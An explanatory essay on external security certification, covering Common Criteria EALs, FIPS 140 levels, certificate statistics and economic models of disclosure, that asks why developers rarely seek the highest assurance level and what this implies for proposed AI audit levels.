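# Why developers rarely seek the highest level of external security audit, and what this suggests for AI audits

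## What is an assurance level, and who chooses it?

In an external security audit, a party independent of the developer examines the security of a product or an organisation. Some audits end in a private report, and others in a certificate that an authorised body issues against a published standard and that any buyer can look up. Most certification schemes offer several grades of examination, called assurance levels. Assurance means grounds for confidence that a security claim is true, and each higher level requires more evidence from the developer and a deeper examination by the auditor. Outside a few regulated products, developers rarely seek the highest level. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now face the same choice, because a proposed scale for auditing them has four levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

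Buyers care about certificates because they usually cannot check security themselves. Many owners of valuable data lack the expertise to judge a product's protections and do not want to rely on the developer's word alone, according to a passage of the Common Criteria standard reproduced in *Developer intro to CC* (2024), training material from the testing company atsec. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, adds an economic reason: often one party pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure. For instance, a firewall maker pays for careful engineering, but the bank that installs the firewall takes the loss when it fails.

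Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) run from EAL1 to EAL7.

### One product, from claim to certificate

The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode is a metal box that lets data travel in only one direction between two networks. An agency can use it to send files into a secret network without letting anything leak back out. The diode's Dutch developer, Fox Crypto, took it through a Common Criteria evaluation that ended in July 2018.

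The developer first writes a security target, a document that specifies what the laboratory will examine (the "target of evaluation"), what the developer claims about it, and the level at which the laboratory will test that claim. The target of evaluation can be a whole product or part of one, but Common Criteria (2022) forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. Fox Crypto's security target covers the whole device, in two versions that differ only in speed, and makes essentially one claim, that data cannot flow backwards. Fox Crypto also assumes that threats come only from the two attached networks, so the customer must keep intruders away from the box and its cables.

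The developer then hires a laboratory. Fox Crypto hired Riscure, a commercial firm also based in Delft. This made Fox Crypto the "sponsor" of its own evaluation, the party that requests and supports it. Riscure could do the work because it held a licence under the Dutch national scheme, which required accreditation as a testing laboratory.

*Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (van der Schoot, 2018) is the public account of Riscure's evaluation. Fox Crypto had three sets of tests: one for the design, one for every unit that leaves the factory, and one for samples from each batch under abnormal operating conditions. Riscure confirmed that these tests covered every security function, repeated some of the tests and added a few of its own. Its evaluators also studied the design and found no potential weakness. They then worked through the known attack techniques, including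 those for smart cards, although the diode has little in common with a smart card. They identified one potential vulnerability to test, and the penetration tests found nothing that an attacker could exploit.

A national body checks the laboratory's work. In the Netherlands in 2018 this was TÜV Rheinland Nederland, which ran the scheme's certification body in cooperation with the interior ministry. It oversaw the evaluation, approved Riscure's technical report and issued the certificate at EAL7 with two additions. The technical report is confidential because it contains proprietary information. Customers get the security target and an 11-page certification report.

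The certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory examined. Under the Common Criteria countries' current rules, it stays on the public list for five years unless the holder extends it. TrustCB, which has since issued certificates under the Dutch scheme, certified the same diode again at the same level. The June 2024 version of the public list, Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, dates that certificate to September 2023.

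A certificate means less than buyers may assume. According to Young's university lecture notes, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, certification by a country means that the evaluation was careful and in good faith, not that the product is suitable or secure.

### Depth of scrutiny and strength of protection

An assurance level measures how hard somebody has looked. It does not measure how much the product protects.

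Microsoft SQL Server 2022, a database engine that must restrict each of its many users to the data they are allowed to see, was certified at a lower level than the diode. Its certificates, dated May 2024, are at EAL2 with one addition. At EAL2 the laboratory works from a basic description of the design, checks a sample of the developer's tests and looks for vulnerabilities that an attacker of basic ability could exploit. It does not need the source code. The diode was examined far more deeply, about as deeply as the standard allows, but its security claim is very narrow, while the database's is broad. The certificates can't be used to decide which product is "more secure", because the two do different jobs.

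The Fort Fox diode is a clearer example. It appears on the list twice with the same model numbers, at EAL7+ from the Netherlands and at EAL4+ from Singapore, because Fox Crypto had the same hardware examined under two different sets of requirements. Similarly, an earlier build of Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 received an EAL4+ certificate in September 2023, eight months before the later build received its EAL2+.

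Anderson separates assurance from what he calls the strength of mechanisms. His example of a weak mechanism is the 40-bit encryption key that US export controls once imposed on products such as DVDs. Even if a laboratory confirmed that a DVD player implemented its cipher without error, the cipher would still be easy to break.

The separation is imperfect, because a developer may have to improve the product to get a higher-level certificate. The higher Common Criteria levels require the product to withstand more capable attackers, and from EAL5 upwards they also require a modular and eventually a simple internal structure. But a higher level never widens the claim, so even at EAL7 the diode's certificate covers only one-way flow.

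### The seven EALs, and the plus sign

Each EAL is a fixed set of requirements from several families, such as design documents, testing, and controls on the development site. Each family has numbered steps, and a higher EAL requires higher steps in the same families or adds new ones. For example, the vulnerability analysis family has five steps, and EAL1 to EAL7 require steps 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, in that order. The table gives the names and contents of the EALs from part 5 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022).

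| Level | Name | What it adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its documentation, if need be without the developer's help | No set grade; the laboratory searches public sources for weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer hands over basic design information and test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, and controls on the development environment | Basic |
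| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail, and access to the source code or circuit design | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted, precisely defined notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a simple, layered design | High |
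| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical descriptions of the design itself, and comprehensive testing | High |

The scale has been stable. The newest edition of this part of the standard, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), is from April 2026. Its draft, which the Slovenian standards institute circulated under the same title (SIST, 2026), keeps all seven levels. The countries behind Common Criteria also declare, on its *Publications* page, that the EALs are equivalent from one version of the criteria to the next, so an EAL4 certificate under the older version 3.1 is comparable with one under the 2022 text.

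A plus sign after the number marks what the standard calls augmentation. The developer takes the whole bundle and then either adds a requirement from a family outside it or replaces one requirement with a higher step from the same family, and has to justify the addition. The standard does not recognise a level with a requirement removed, such as "EAL4 minus". The diode's two additions are a summary of its architecture and a systematic procedure for fixing flaws found after sale.

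A buyer learns very little from the plus sign alone. Fortinet's firewall software FortiOS 7.0.7 and the Singapore certificate for the Fort Fox diode both count as EAL4+. Fortinet's addition is a procedure for fixing flaws, which developers often add and which none of the seven bundles includes. The diode's addition is the top step of vulnerability analysis, which requires a search for weaknesses as deep as the one in EAL6 and EAL7, and deeper than the one Fortinet's software underwent.

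### Certificates with no EAL

Many entries on the public list are marked "PP Compliant" and have no EAL. PP stands for protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or disk encryption. In the general model of Common Criteria, groups of buyers can use a protection profile to state what they need from any product of that type without reference to one developer's design, whereas a security target describes a particular product. Developers and laboratories can also join the technical working groups that draft profiles.

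A profile can come with an EAL. The certificate for Spain's electronic passport, for example, lists several protection profiles and the level EAL4+. But the 2022 version of the standard formalised a stricter arrangement called exact conformance, under which the evaluation may not go beyond the scope of the profile. If such a profile includes an EAL, the developer may not augment it. The profile can also specify test activities for that type of product, which the laboratory follows instead of using the general scale. A developer who takes this route has no level to choose, and the product either conforms to the profile or fails.

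Some developers take both routes. Fortinet obtained an EAL4+ certificate for firewalls running FortiOS 6.2.7 in October 2021 and a "PP Compliant" certificate for the same software version three months later. Canada issued both. The list doesn't include reasons, but the most likely one is that different customers ask for different certificates.

### The four levels of FIPS 140

The other scheme with a long record of certificates at several levels is FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and hold the keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, offers what NIST, the US standards institute, calls "four increasing, qualitative levels of security". In outline, following Intertek's *FIPS 140-3 is the de-facto standard to certify cryptography*, a testing company's summary, they are:

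- Level 1: approved algorithms and production-grade components.
- Level 2: evidence of tampering, such as a seal that shows when somebody has opened the case, and authentication by role.
- Level 3: hardware that resists tampering, authentication of individual users, and separate handling of keys and other critical data.
- Level 4: the strongest physical protection, including protection against abnormal conditions such as extreme temperature or voltage.

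Each step up the FIPS 140 scale requires more evidence, as the consultancy Corsec's guide *FIPS 140-3* explains, but also more engineering in the product. The EALs mostly keep these two requirements separate. Under the older FIPS 140-2, Level 1 required no physical protection beyond production-grade parts, according to *FIPS 140-2 levels explained* by the storage maker DataLocker. A Level 3 module must have built-in tamper resistance, which extra documentation cannot replace. A higher FIPS 140 level therefore partly indicates a stronger product, and a developer may stop at Level 1 simply because it sells software, which has no physical casing to protect.

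According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, FIPS 140-2 certificates move to the programme's historical list on 21 September 2026. FIPS 140-2 and its successor, FIPS 140-3, both have four levels.

### Developer, buyer, regulator

The developer formally chooses the assurance level, because the developer writes the security target and pays for the evaluation. The EAL scale "balances the level of assurance obtained with the cost and feasibility" of getting it. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level that a developer is likely to be able to add economically to an existing product line, and a product at EAL5 is expected to have had that level as a goal from the design stage. A company that considers certification only after shipping has therefore, in practice, already ruled out the upper part of the scale.

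Buyers influence the developer by setting a required level, the minimum they will accept. They can write it into a tender, or join with others to write a protection profile. A developer may exceed the required level, but then has to find some other return on the extra expense. Buyers do not necessarily want the maximum. Anderson's "rational PC user" wants medium assurance, since high assurance would be expensive and an occasional virus is tolerable. Anderson adds that customers want less security than would be best for society, because much of the harm from an insecure machine on the internet falls on other people.

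That gap is one argument for a regulator, who can make a certificate a condition of sale or use. US federal agencies, for example, must use FIPS 140-3 for cryptographic modules that they or their contractors operate. Governments also buy a great deal of security equipment, so the same state can be both regulator and customer, and military buyers have gone further than most in asking for mathematical methods. But a rule that requires a certificate doesn't necessarily require the highest level. FIPS 140 has four levels so that one standard can serve a wide range of uses, and a module that passes at Level 1 is validated.

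## How many products hold the highest certificates?

In July 2025, Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* contained 1,786 current certificates, and only five of them were at EAL7, the highest level. Another 171 were at EAL6 and 353 were at EAL5, so about 30% of all certificates were at EAL5 or above. Many developers go through demanding evaluations but stop before the highest level.

| Level | Without a plus sign | With a plus sign | Total | Share of all current certificates |
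|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.3% |
| EAL6 | 2 | 169 | 171 | 9.6% |
| EAL5 | 9 | 344 | 353 | 19.8% |
| EAL4 | 12 | 361 | 373 | 20.9% |
| EAL3 | 19 | 83 | 102 | 5.7% |
| EAL2 | 92 | 163 | 255 | 14.3% |
| EAL1 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 1.1% |
| No EAL | | | 455 | 25.5% |
| Other labels ("Basic", "US Standard") | | | 52 | 2.9% |

Of the 897 certificates from EAL4 to EAL6, 874 have a plus sign, which means the product was evaluated against more than the level's standard bundle of requirements. Developers, or the buyers behind a protection profile, add the requirements they care about and leave out the rest of the next level.

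The step from EAL6 to EAL7 also adds less than readers might expect from the numbering. The developer has more to prove, but the laboratory does not have to search any harder for weaknesses.

### The products at EAL7

France issued three of the five EAL7 certificates, in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Germany issued one in 2021 and the Netherlands one in 2023.

The Dutch certificate is for the Fort Fox data diode. It is valid until September 2028, according to sec-certs' *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, a record from a software tool that collects certification data. Buyers looking for the diode may need to search under a different company name, because TrustCB's *Certificate* is now in the name of Sentyron. Sentyron has the same Delft address as Fox Crypto, the holder named on TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate* for the earlier evaluation.

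The German certificate is for another data diode, the Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE from the Danish company Arbit Cyber Defence Systems. It is a sealed module that plugs into network equipment. Light arrives at its input, and a photodiode turns it into an electrical signal at the output. If the customer installs it as instructed, the module cannot emit light that carries information back. BSI (2026), the latest certification report from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, notes that the module has no logical behaviour. It has no settings, return values or error messages.

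The French certificate from 2023 is for a Java Card virtual machine by Thales, a large French maker of smart cards (sec-certs, *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine Version 5.1 (ANSSI-CC-2023/45)*). This is the software on a card's chip that runs other small programs, called applets, such as one for electronic signatures. Thales renewed the certificate in February 2026. Extracts from the new security target in sec-certs' *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine* indicate that the mathematical part is narrow. The formal model covers the instructions that the virtual machine executes, but not loading, installing or deleting applets. The wider Java Card system on the same card has a separate certificate.

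In all three cases the developer submitted something very small for evaluation. For each of the two diodes, the developer made only one claim, about the direction of a signal, and Thales separated the core of its card software from the functions around it. This is probably because EAL7 requires a mathematical description of the design, and the effort of writing one grows quickly with the size of the product.

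All three developers have also obtained a second certificate, so a new certificate at the highest level does not necessarily mean that a new developer has reached it. Fox Crypto's diode received EAL7+ certificates in 2018 and 2023, Arbit's diode received them in 2021 and 2026, and Thales's virtual machine received EAL7 certificates in 2023 and 2026. Thales's first certificate remains valid until November 2028, so at least four EAL7 certificates were in force in autumn 2026 for only three products.

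Under the international recognition arrangement, other countries recognise the German and Dutch certificates only up to EAL2, plus the procedure for fixing flaws, even though the certificates state a higher level. The French cybersecurity agency's certificate for Thales's virtual machine has a similar note limiting recognition to EAL2 (ANSSI, 2023).

### Three countries and one type of product

France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 508 of the 529 current certificates at EAL5 or above. Those 508 are more than half of the three countries' 958 certificates. Of the 828 certificates from all other countries, 21 are at EAL5 or above, 15 of them from Spain.

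None of the 181 US certificates has an EAL, because the US scheme evaluates products against protection profiles instead. Canada (98 of 135) and Japan (90 of 137) also issued most of their certificates without one. These three countries issued four-fifths of the certificates in the "No EAL" row.

Developers can have their products certified outside their home country. jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024*, an annual count by a Spanish testing laboratory, lists 27 products by Samsung for 2024, while South Korea's scheme issued only 15 certificates to all developers that year. Samsung must have obtained many of its certificates abroad. The concentration in three European countries mainly reflects where developers take a certain type of product for certification.

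That product type is chips and smart cards, which make up 712 of the 1,786 current certificates (40%). They dominate the high levels mostly because rules in their markets require high-level certification. Network equipment and multi-function devices (office machines that print, copy and scan) mainly have lower EALs, according to jtsec's *2019 Common Criteria Statistics Report*.

The choice of protection profile shows the same split. In Europe, 43% of the products certified against a profile in 2024 used the one for security chips. In North America, the most common profile was the one for network devices, used by 42% of such products.

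Five makers of chips or smart cards (NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Thales) together had 128 products certified in 2024, a third of the world total. The 529 certificates at EAL5 and above therefore represent far fewer than 529 separate decisions to seek a high level of certification.

### Has the top grown?

EAL6 has grown quickly, while EAL7 has stayed close to zero. The table shows each level's share of newly issued certificates, taken from jtsec's two reports. The five-year periods include the single years listed below them.

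| Certificates issued in | EAL1–3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 | No EAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 28% | 18% | 20% | 4% | 0.1% | 29% |
| of which 2019 | 21% | 20% | 14% | 7% | 0% | 37% |
| 2020–2024 | 20% | 21% | 18% | 9% | 0.3% | 32% |
| of which 2024 | 13% | 16% | 20% | 13% | 0.3% | 39% |

The number of EAL6 certificates rose from 27 in 2019 to 49 in 2024. The official list also shows a rise, with 30 current EAL6 certificates from 2021, 33 from 2022, 34 from 2023 and 50 from 2024.

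Developers obtained about two EAL7 certificates in 2015–2019 and six in 2020–2024. With so few certificates, a single renewal changes the size of the increase, and some of the six are renewals. No developer obtained an EAL7 certificate in 2019, and only one did in 2024.

The lower levels have declined the most. EAL2 fell from 21% of certificates in 2015–2019 to 9% in 2024. Over the same period, certificates without an EAL grew, and so did those at EAL6, so the market seems to be splitting between products that follow a profile with no level and products certified at fairly high levels. If demand for scrutiny were rising generally, we would expect some growth at EAL7 too, but there is little sign of that so far.

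In its reports, the laboratory jtsec uses "high assurance" for everything from EAL4 upwards, which covers about half of all certificates in 2024. Counting only from EAL5 upwards reduces the share to a third.

### Why counts differ

Someone who repeats this count from another source will probably get different numbers, for several reasons.

The dates in sec-certs' Common Criteria listing from mid-2026 indicate that US certificates last two years instead of the usual five. The United States issued 19% of new certificates in 2024 but had 10% of current ones in July 2025. Certificates without an EAL were 39% of new certificates and 25% of current ones. Counting current certificates therefore makes levels look more popular, relative to profiles, than they are among developers who certify today.

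**The archive.** The official list also has 4,417 archived certificates, more than twice the number of current ones. Some totals include both current and archived certificates. The main dataset in sec-certs' *Data* contained 6,788 certificates in August 2026, far more than the number in force. Including the archive also changes the mix of products, because older certificates cover different kinds. Chips and smart cards make up 40% of current certificates. In both the official list and sec-certs' Common Criteria statistics, they make up only about a third of all certificates ever issued. Operating systems make up a larger share of the archive, with 200 archived certificates and 39 current ones.

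One product can receive many certificates. Between 26 May and 1 June 2026, France issued 11 certificates for CombICAO, an applet for electronic identity documents. They cover different applet versions, chip platforms and ways of controlling access to the data. Eight were at EAL5+ and three at EAL4+. A count of certificates would therefore show eight additions near the top of the scale in a single week, all for variants of one developer's applet.

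The official list can count a product more than once if it belongs to several categories, and it misses certificates that appear only on the websites of national certification bodies. At the end of 2024, jtsec found 382 certificates for that year, 356 on the official site and 26 elsewhere. By July 2025 the official figure for 2024 had risen to 393, probably because of late additions and duplicates. jtsec's figures for 2019 also differ, from 368 products in its report for that year to 308 in a chart in its 2024 report.

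These discrepancies are small for the middle of the scale, but they matter for EAL7. jtsec counts six EAL7 certificates for 2020–2024, while the official list had five. The extra one appears to be a Dutch certificate from 2024, a year for which the official list has none at EAL7. The Dutch scheme also issued three certificates in 2024 whose details it withholds. Some of them could be at a high level, since a buyer with secrets to protect may want a thorough audit and no publicity. Even if all three were at EAL7, that level's share of certificates would stay below 1%.

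Comparisons with later years will be harder. According to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since March 2026. EUCC, an EU-wide scheme based on Common Criteria, has replaced them. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and a product at EAL5 can count as "high", so a count by EUCC level would not distinguish EAL5 from EAL7. For now, the CombICAO certificates, which France issued under EUCC, still show an EAL too.

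The two EAL7 renewals of 2026, for Arbit and Thales, date from the last two weeks before the change. The developers may have wanted to finish under the old rules, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. EUCC started slowly, and a separate dataset, also called sec-certs' *Data*, had 36 EUCC certificates in early June 2026.

Labels are changing in the United States as well. The sec-certs listing shows two US certificates from May and June 2026 as EAL1, one for a Juniper network switch and one for a Zebra handheld device, while others from the same weeks have no level. If this continues, EAL1 will seem to become more common even though laboratories examine the products in the same way as before.

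A newer count by level may soon settle some of this. ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a talk scheduled for 29 September at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome, is about data from jtsec's counting tool. The announcement describes a planned analysis of whether EUCC has changed the number of certificates, but contains no figures.

### FIPS 140

The evidence is weaker for cryptographic modules. NIST's public search page had 771 active certificates in late 2026, the newest from 26 November. The results table gives each module's maker, name, type and date but not its security level, so it doesn't show how many modules are at each level from 1 to 4.

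*FIPS 140*, from sec-certs, plots the average level of modules by year on a scale that runs from 1.0 to 2.2. This suggests that a typical module is at Level 1 or 2, but a sizeable group could be at Level 4. If 40% of modules were at Level 4 and the rest at Level 1, the average would be 2.2.

Such a large group is unlikely, given the types of module that are certified. Of the hundred newest certificates in NIST's table, 49 are for hardware, 39 for software, and 12 for firmware or a mixture. Levels 3 and 4 largely concern physical protection, so developers of software modules have little reason to aim for them. Many of the hardware entries are parts of a larger chip, such as Qualcomm's and Google's encryption engines for phones, rather than boxes with a tamper-resistant case. Level 4 is therefore probably rare, but the evidence does not support a percentage, let alone one as exact as the 0.3%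 for EAL7.

As in the Common Criteria data, one product can hold several certificates, and many certificates are no longer active. In September 2026 Motorola Solutions received two certificates for the same radio encryption engine, one at Level 2 and one at Level 3. Qualcomm's "Crypto Engine Core" appears five times among the hundred newest certificates. The archived share is even larger than in Common Criteria. Certificate numbers have passed 5,600, and only about one in seven certificates is still active.

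Counts of active FIPS 140 certificates from before and after 21 September 2026 may not be comparable, because FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to the historical list on that date. If they did, the 771 active certificates all fall under FIPS 140-3. An earlier count would include many older modules whose makers had not yet finished the new validation or had decided against it. If the share of Level 4 differs between the two counts, the reason may be that makers of some kinds of module switched to the new standard earlier than others.

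## When does a higher certificate pay for itself?

A developer who moves up an assurance level pays more and may not gain a single customer. For each level k, with "no certificate" as one of the options, the developer's net gain is

V(k) = R(k) + L(k) − C(k)

and the developer does best at the level where V is largest.

R(k) is the total profit over the certificate's life from buyers who accept level k. It normally stays the same or rises with k, because a buyer who accepts EAL2 will usually accept EAL4 too. Buyers who insist on a protection profile without an EAL are an exception, since a high EAL does not satisfy them. L(k) is the loss the developer itself avoids, such as the cost of recalls, emergency fixes or lawsuits, because the evaluation uncovers flaws early. C(k) is the cost of getting and keeping the certificate, including the laboratory's fee, redesign, staff time, sales lost while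 the evaluation runs, and renewal.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. A firewall maker compares three levels and expects its own losses to be the same at each, so L is zero.

| Level | Profit from buyers, R | Full cost, C | Net gain, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 2.85 |
| EAL4 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| EAL7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | −1.3 |

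The developer stops at EAL4. Going from EAL2 to EAL4 costs an extra 0.35 million and brings in 0.6 million, but going on to EAL7 costs another 4.5 million and brings in 0.1 million.

If we add one more buyer, say a defence ministry, that is worth 6 million in profit and accepts nothing below EAL7, R at EAL7 rises to 9.7 million and the net gain to 4.7 million. The other two rows don't change, so the developer now chooses EAL7. Any buyer that accepts only EAL7 and is worth more than 4.4 million would have the same effect.

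EAL7 is the better choice for the developer only because the ministry refuses to buy at EAL4. If the ministry preferred EAL7 but would settle for EAL4, the developer would get the ministry's 6 million at either level. Its net gain would be 9.1 million at EAL4 and 4.7 million at EAL7, so it would stay at EAL4. Buyers who would like more scrutiny but would buy without it do not affect the developer's choice.

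The developer pays for the evaluation before the ministry chooses, so it also has to expect to win the contract. Suppose two identical firewall makers both reach EAL7 and each has an even chance of winning. The contract is then worth 3 million to each on average. That leaves each a net gain of 1.7 million, less than the 3.1 million it could have had at EAL4, so the contract is only big enough to bring one developer to EAL7.

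Setting L to zero is a strong assumption. Avoided losses alone would justify EAL7 only if it saved the firewall maker 4.4 million more than the EAL4 evaluation does. Savings that large are more plausible for a chip that nobody can repair after sale than for software that the developer can patch over the internet.

### Why certificates gather at required levels

R rises in steps. If no buyer in the example requires EAL5 or EAL6, R stays at 3.6 million from EAL4 through EAL6 while the cost keeps growing, so neither EAL5 nor EAL6 can be the best choice. We should therefore expect developers to cluster at levels that somebody requires. A developer who would narrowly miss a requirement has a strong reason to do the extra work to meet it, but little reason to go further.

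The EAL scale is too coarse to show near misses, because the public list does not record by how much a product passed. Near misses are easier to see in a scheme that awards points, such as LEED, an American rating scheme for green buildings. LEED adds up points for features such as energy use and water efficiency, then gives the building one of four labels: Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) examined the scores of 5,238 new buildings under versions of LEED with a maximum of 69 points.

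| Label | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Silver (33 points) | 66 | 494 |
| Gold (39 points) | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum (52 points) | 1 | 65 |

A building with 39 points is barely greener than one with 38, so differences in performance cannot explain these jumps. Matisoff and colleagues found no significant jump at 43 points, where the label does not change. They compared the scores with a smooth curve and estimated that almost 19% of the buildings scored higher than they would have without the labels. The percentage depends on the choice of curve, but the clustering is obvious from the raw counts.

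Matisoff and colleagues use a theoretical model close to the formula above. In it, once a building has passed a threshold, its owner makes only those further improvements that pay for themselves through lower running costs. In practice, some builders aim a little above the minimum in case reviewers reject some of their points.

Only 5.3% of the buildings reached Platinum. Non-profit owners reached it about twice as often as companies (8.8% against 4.3%), and Matisoff and colleagues suggest that non-profits may value social benefits more. AI developers with a public mission might similarly seek a higher level of audit than the profit formula implies.

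A less formal analysis of 30,000 newer LEED projects, published on the trade site Building Enclosure, found a similar pattern. The most common scores were one point above the minimum for Silver, at the minimum for Gold, and three points above the minimum for Platinum. But among buildings with the lowest label, the most common score was two points short of Silver. Some of those builders may have aimed for Silver but lost points in the review, which comes too late to change the building much.

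The comparison with security is limited because LEED builders can often buy one more point, whereas a step up the EAL scale may require a different design. LEED labels also attract tenants who have no formal requirement for certification. That may be one reason Platinum is much more common among LEED buildings than EAL7 is among Common Criteria certificates.

### Why buyers ask for certificates at all

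The example took buyers' demands as given. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic explanation for them, describing what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average quality of these cars is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them too, so no car is sold at any price.

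Real markets for security products have not collapsed like this, but a developer who spends more on security than its rivals still cannot charge for the difference if buyers cannot see it. Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, point out that sellers rarely offer warranties where customers struggle to judge quality even after the purchase. Security is hard to judge in this way, since a customer who knows of no break-in may have a secure product or may just have been lucky. With warranties likely to be rare, buyers have more need for certificates.

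### Why good sellers do not all certify

If certificates solve Akerlof's problem, one might expect every good developer to get the highest one it can. According to a well-known argument, this should happen even if no rule requires it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label says "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even without any competitors. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. Buyers assume that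 anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman tells them everything that matters.

Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses first to stand out, then the second best does so for the same reason, and so on down to the worst. In a security market, unravelling would lead buyers to assume that an uncertified product was insecure and that a product certified at EAL4 could not pass at EAL5.

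Buyers clearly don't read certificates that way. Dranove and Jin list the assumptions behind the argument, and security certification violates most of them:

  * Disclosure has to be free. When it costs money, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. Everyone else has an innocent excuse for silence, so buyers cannot treat silence as proof of poor quality.

  * Sellers have to know their own quality. A developer does not know about flaws that nobody has found yet, so an evaluation may bring bad news.

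  * Quality has to lie on a single scale, which is not true of security.

  * Buyers have to value every improvement, but many are content with medium assurance.

  * Buyers have to notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may stubbornly believe their own doctors are above average, so hospitals lose little by not publishing their ratings. Similarly, a buyer who has never heard of EAL7 will not hold its absence against a product.

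  * Rivalry between sellers must not affect the decision. Under some conditions two rivals both stay silent even if disclosure is free, because disclosure could lead them to compete harder on price.

Cost is probably the most important of these at the top of the scale. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) gives a simple model in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers pay what they expect the quality to be, and a certificate that reveals the exact quality costs c. If only sellers above some quality x certify, buyers expect an uncertified seller to have the average quality of that group, x/2. The seller at x is indifferent between certifying and not certifying when x − c = x/2, so x = 2c. The top 80% of sellers therefore certify when the cost is 0.1, but only the top 20% do when it is 0.4.

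Dranove and Jin mention another deterrent, which is that a seller with a high rating today may fear having to disclose a lower one later. This matters for certificates that expire, because a developer who reaches EAL7 once and renews at EAL4 may have to explain the change, unlike one who has always held EAL4.

Buyers' limited attention also affects what developers disclose. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. A busy buyer of security products may take in little beyond the product's name and its EAL. A developer can therefore pair a high level with a narrow scope, and only buyers who read the security target will notice.

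### How much the certifier reveals

Certifiers also decide how much buyers learn. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that in some settings a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Sellers pay mainly because buyers are suspicious of uncertified products, so the certifier earns the most if nearly all sellers can pass.

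Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Dranove and Jin are less optimistic, because sellers may shop around for the most generous certifier, as developers might with Common Criteria laboratories. Lizzeri's result applies only loosely to security schemes, since public agencies run many of the certification bodies and do not aim to maximise profit.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen reach a similar conclusion for a certifier that only wants to inform buyers. When a certificate costs 0.4 in their model, only the top 20% of sellers get certified under exact grades. With a single pass mark at the midpoint, the top half get certified, because passing raises buyers' estimate of a seller's quality from 0.25 to 0.75, and that gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. A pass is less precise than an exact grade, but buyers learn something about many more sellers, and the average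 squared error of their estimates falls by about half. When certificates cost little, exact grades inform buyers better.

A scheme that offers both a plain pass and exact grades does better still in this example. Sellers between 0.4 and 0.8 take the plain pass, and the top 20% have their exact quality revealed. A top tier that few sellers use is therefore not necessarily a design fault, since it can separate the best sellers without putting off those in the middle.

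Some evidence suggests that certifiers behave this way. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels from developed countries had exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels in their data had fine or exact grades, though five is a very small sample. Governments can grade finely because sellers must take part.

These models mostly treat quality as fixed. When sellers can choose how good to make the product, a certifier gives them a reason to improve it, but quality is still lower than if buyers could see it perfectly, according to *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001).

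### Harm to people outside the sale

The formula has no term for harm to third parties. Suppose an attacker takes over a badly secured firewall and uses it to attack a hospital that wasn't a customer and had no say in the assurance level. The firewall's buyer has some influence, because a buyer who expects to bear a loss may pay more for a certified product, and that payment is included in R. The hospital's losses are included in neither R nor L unless a court, a contract or a regulator puts them there.

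In the invented example without the ministry, suppose that moving from EAL4 to EAL7 would spare outsiders 5 million in harm. The developer still compares 0.1 million in extra profit with 4.5 million in extra cost, and stays at EAL4. Counting everyone, the step is worth 5.1 million and costs 4.5 million, so it should go ahead. (This treats the developer's extra profit as a gain to society, which is only roughly right, since some of it may come at rivals' expense.)

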